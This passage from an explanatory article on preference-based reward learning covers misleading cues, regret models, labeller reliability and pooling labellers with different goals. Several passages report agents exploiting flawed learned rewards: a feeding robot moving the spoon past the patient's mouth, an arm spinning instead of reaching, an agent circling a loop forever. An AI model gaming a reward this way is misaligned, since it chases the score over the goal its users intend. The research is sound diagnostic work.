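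In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model should have learned to reward a smaller distance between spoon and mouth, but it learned to reward a smaller signed difference, which is negative when the spoon is past the mouth. Under both rules, a spoon 2 cm in front of the mouth scores higher than one 10 cm in front. But under the learned rule, a spoon 5 cm past the mouth scores higher still, because its signed difference is −5. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Held-out pairs couldn't expose the mistake because hardly any of them showed the spoon past the mouth.

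The reaching arm learned to spin instead of reach, which anyone watching would notice within seconds. In the training data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward. The arm spun much faster than in any of that data and earned a learned reward of 45, compared with 3 for actually reaching.

The 52,326 labels contain less information than their number suggests, because they cover all the pairs among only 324 trajectories. An error-free ranking of those trajectories would determine every label, and it takes about 2,240 bits to specify. Success at feeding rose a great deal with more labels, but success at reaching and scratching barely improved with 67 times as many.

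Changing what the reward model could observe often worked better. Performance on the reaching task improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speeds. This didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was also relevant to the true reward. Performance on the scratching task improved greatly when they added an input recording whether a scratch had happened. In another feeding test, the success rate was 97% when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it couldn't. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though the agent couldn't observe the food, so only the reward model needed the missing information.

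Labelling clips of the agent's new behaviour during training should also help, because people can mark down faults such as the spinning arm, but it may not be enough. Tien and colleagues added labels on ten new trajectories in each of 50 rounds, comparing them with one another and with all the original ones, which took at least 445 labels per round. The reward model still predicted preferences well, and the agent still performed poorly. This preliminary test kept adjusting an already misled reward model, so starting afresh with the new labels might have worked better. A team could also add clips that separate the cue from the goal, such as a spoon that goes past the mouth.

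A different answer format may also help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and calms when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so the reward model can learn to reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. Choosing pairs by information gain was often no better than ordinary preference learning. The researchers' method chose informative trajectories and used comparisons to place each one in a single ranking, from which it derived many more labels. With the same number of comparisons, the average score on a task with lava rose from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer runs relied on the misleading cue. This is modest evidence, since there were only five runs per task and the p-values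 were as high as 0.1. The simulated answers also contained few errors, which matters because a ranking can turn one mistake into many wrong labels.

### When people judge the decisions

The software usually assumes that people judge clips by summed reward, when they may be judging by regret. Besides the reward in the clip, regret depends on how good the situation is at the start and end. If chance plays no part, then

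$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[R + V(\text{end})\big]$$

where R is the reward in the clip and V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a situation.

Suppose a van loses 1 point per step and is six steps from its goal. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and the second has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The regret model therefore gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first.

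On the 1,812 human answers about the delivery van, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The choice of clips also mattered a great deal. The researchers collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without that batch, the model's policies did worse than acting at random.

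The wrong assumption doesn't always do much harm. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that when people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by summed reward, the software learns how far each action falls short of the best available one. If it learns this perfectly, the best action in every situation scores 0 and the others score less, so an agent that maximises the total still chooses the best actions. Knox and colleagues offer this as a reason why the usual method works so well in practice.

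Small errors can spoil this result. If the best action on each of four squares in a loop scores 0.1 instead of 0, each lap earns 0.4 and the agent can do best by circling forever. An agent that circles without finishing is a warning sign. The agent avoids this problem if it picks the highest-scoring action in each situation without adding up scores over time, because raising every action's score equally doesn't change which is highest.

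A team can also change people's answers by rewording the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, researchers asked groups of nine people differently worded questions. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards summed reward by a small but statistically significant amount (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them towards regret, but not significantly. Answers to the neutral question were already fairly close to regret, which left less room for change.

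Training people to calculate one of the two quantities had a larger effect, but it was tiring. After training on one task, people carried the summed-reward rule over to a new task but not the regret rule, and those trained on regret reported more trouble staying focused. People trained on summed reward followed that rule more closely, yet the rewards learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attributed this to summed-reward comparisons leaving parts of the reward function undetermined. Rewording the question is the easiest thing to try first. Fitting a regret model instead takes more computation because the software must keep estimating the best that the agent could do from each situation.

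### Misjudging how reliable people are

The Bradley–Terry formula can include a reliability factor β, which multiplies the difference in total reward. A β of 0 means people choose at random, and a high β means they almost never pick the worse clip. Many researchers set β to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that setting β too high does more damage than setting it too low.

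Suppose the better clip scores 2 higher and the person picks the other one by mistake. The true reward function gives that answer a probability of 12% with β = 1, but only 0.005% with β = 5, so one mistake reduces the true reward function's likelihood by a factor about 2,600 times larger. If the person never errs, the true reward function fits the answers as well as any other for any value of β.

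Many neural reward models can make up for a wrong β by rescaling their rewards, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. The choice of β matters when something fixes the scale of the rewards, such as a limit on the size of the weights or a handwritten reward that the team adds to the learned one. Rescaling doesn't correct an error in the assumed rate of random answers, which Christiano and colleagues fixed at 10%.

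Ghosal and colleagues measured β by giving people known reward functions and asking them to answer accordingly. In their simulations, five answers for each of four reward functions were enough to clearly improve the learned rewards when the simulated person was unreliable. At 4 seconds each, those 20 comparisons take a little over a minute, plus the time to explain the rules. Seven people also gave both comparisons and demonstrations. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls, but made no difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It could make a difference for comparisons between clips that are harder to judge.

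β is a single number, so it can't describe every kind of mistake. In simulated demonstrations, fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but not when they were overly optimistic about what would happen. When software chooses among several kinds of question, guessing β too low can make it undervalue the kinds that people answer well.

### Pooling people who want different things

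If labellers have different goals, a single reward model averages them. For example, if 60% prefer a fast, careless clip to a slow, careful one, the model gives the fast clip a reward 0.41 higher. An agent that maximises this reward is fast and careless every time, so it never does what the other 40% prefer. More labels only make the estimate of the 60–40 split more precise.

Disagreement between labellers with different goals looks the same as random error unless several people judge the same pairs. Two labellers with the same goal, who each repeat 90% of their own answers, should agree with each other about 90% of the time if their errors are independent. If they agree on only 65% of 50 shared pairs, with a margin of error of about 13 points, they probably have different goals. Judging the 50 pairs takes each labeller just over three minutes at 4 seconds per pair.

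Clear instructions can fix this if the project has a single goal, but a robot for people who want different things needs more than one reward model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. They simulated 30 users of walking and running robots. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, including steady posture and low energy use, and rated 50 or 100 clips as good or bad.

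The method starts with a few reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's ratings. It then refits each model, mainly to the ratings of the users assigned to it, and repeats both steps. With 50 ratings per user and five groups, each model is trained on about 300 ratings, compared with 50 for a model of one person.

Using three or five groups gave higher satisfaction than a pooled model or individual models, both on average and among the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the ratings. More labels per person would help the individual models, which had too few ratings to learn from, but wouldn't fix the pooled model. Kim and colleagues haven't tried the method with real people or with comparisons. A team that uses it also has to choose the number of groups, and each extra group adds another policy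 to train and test for safety.
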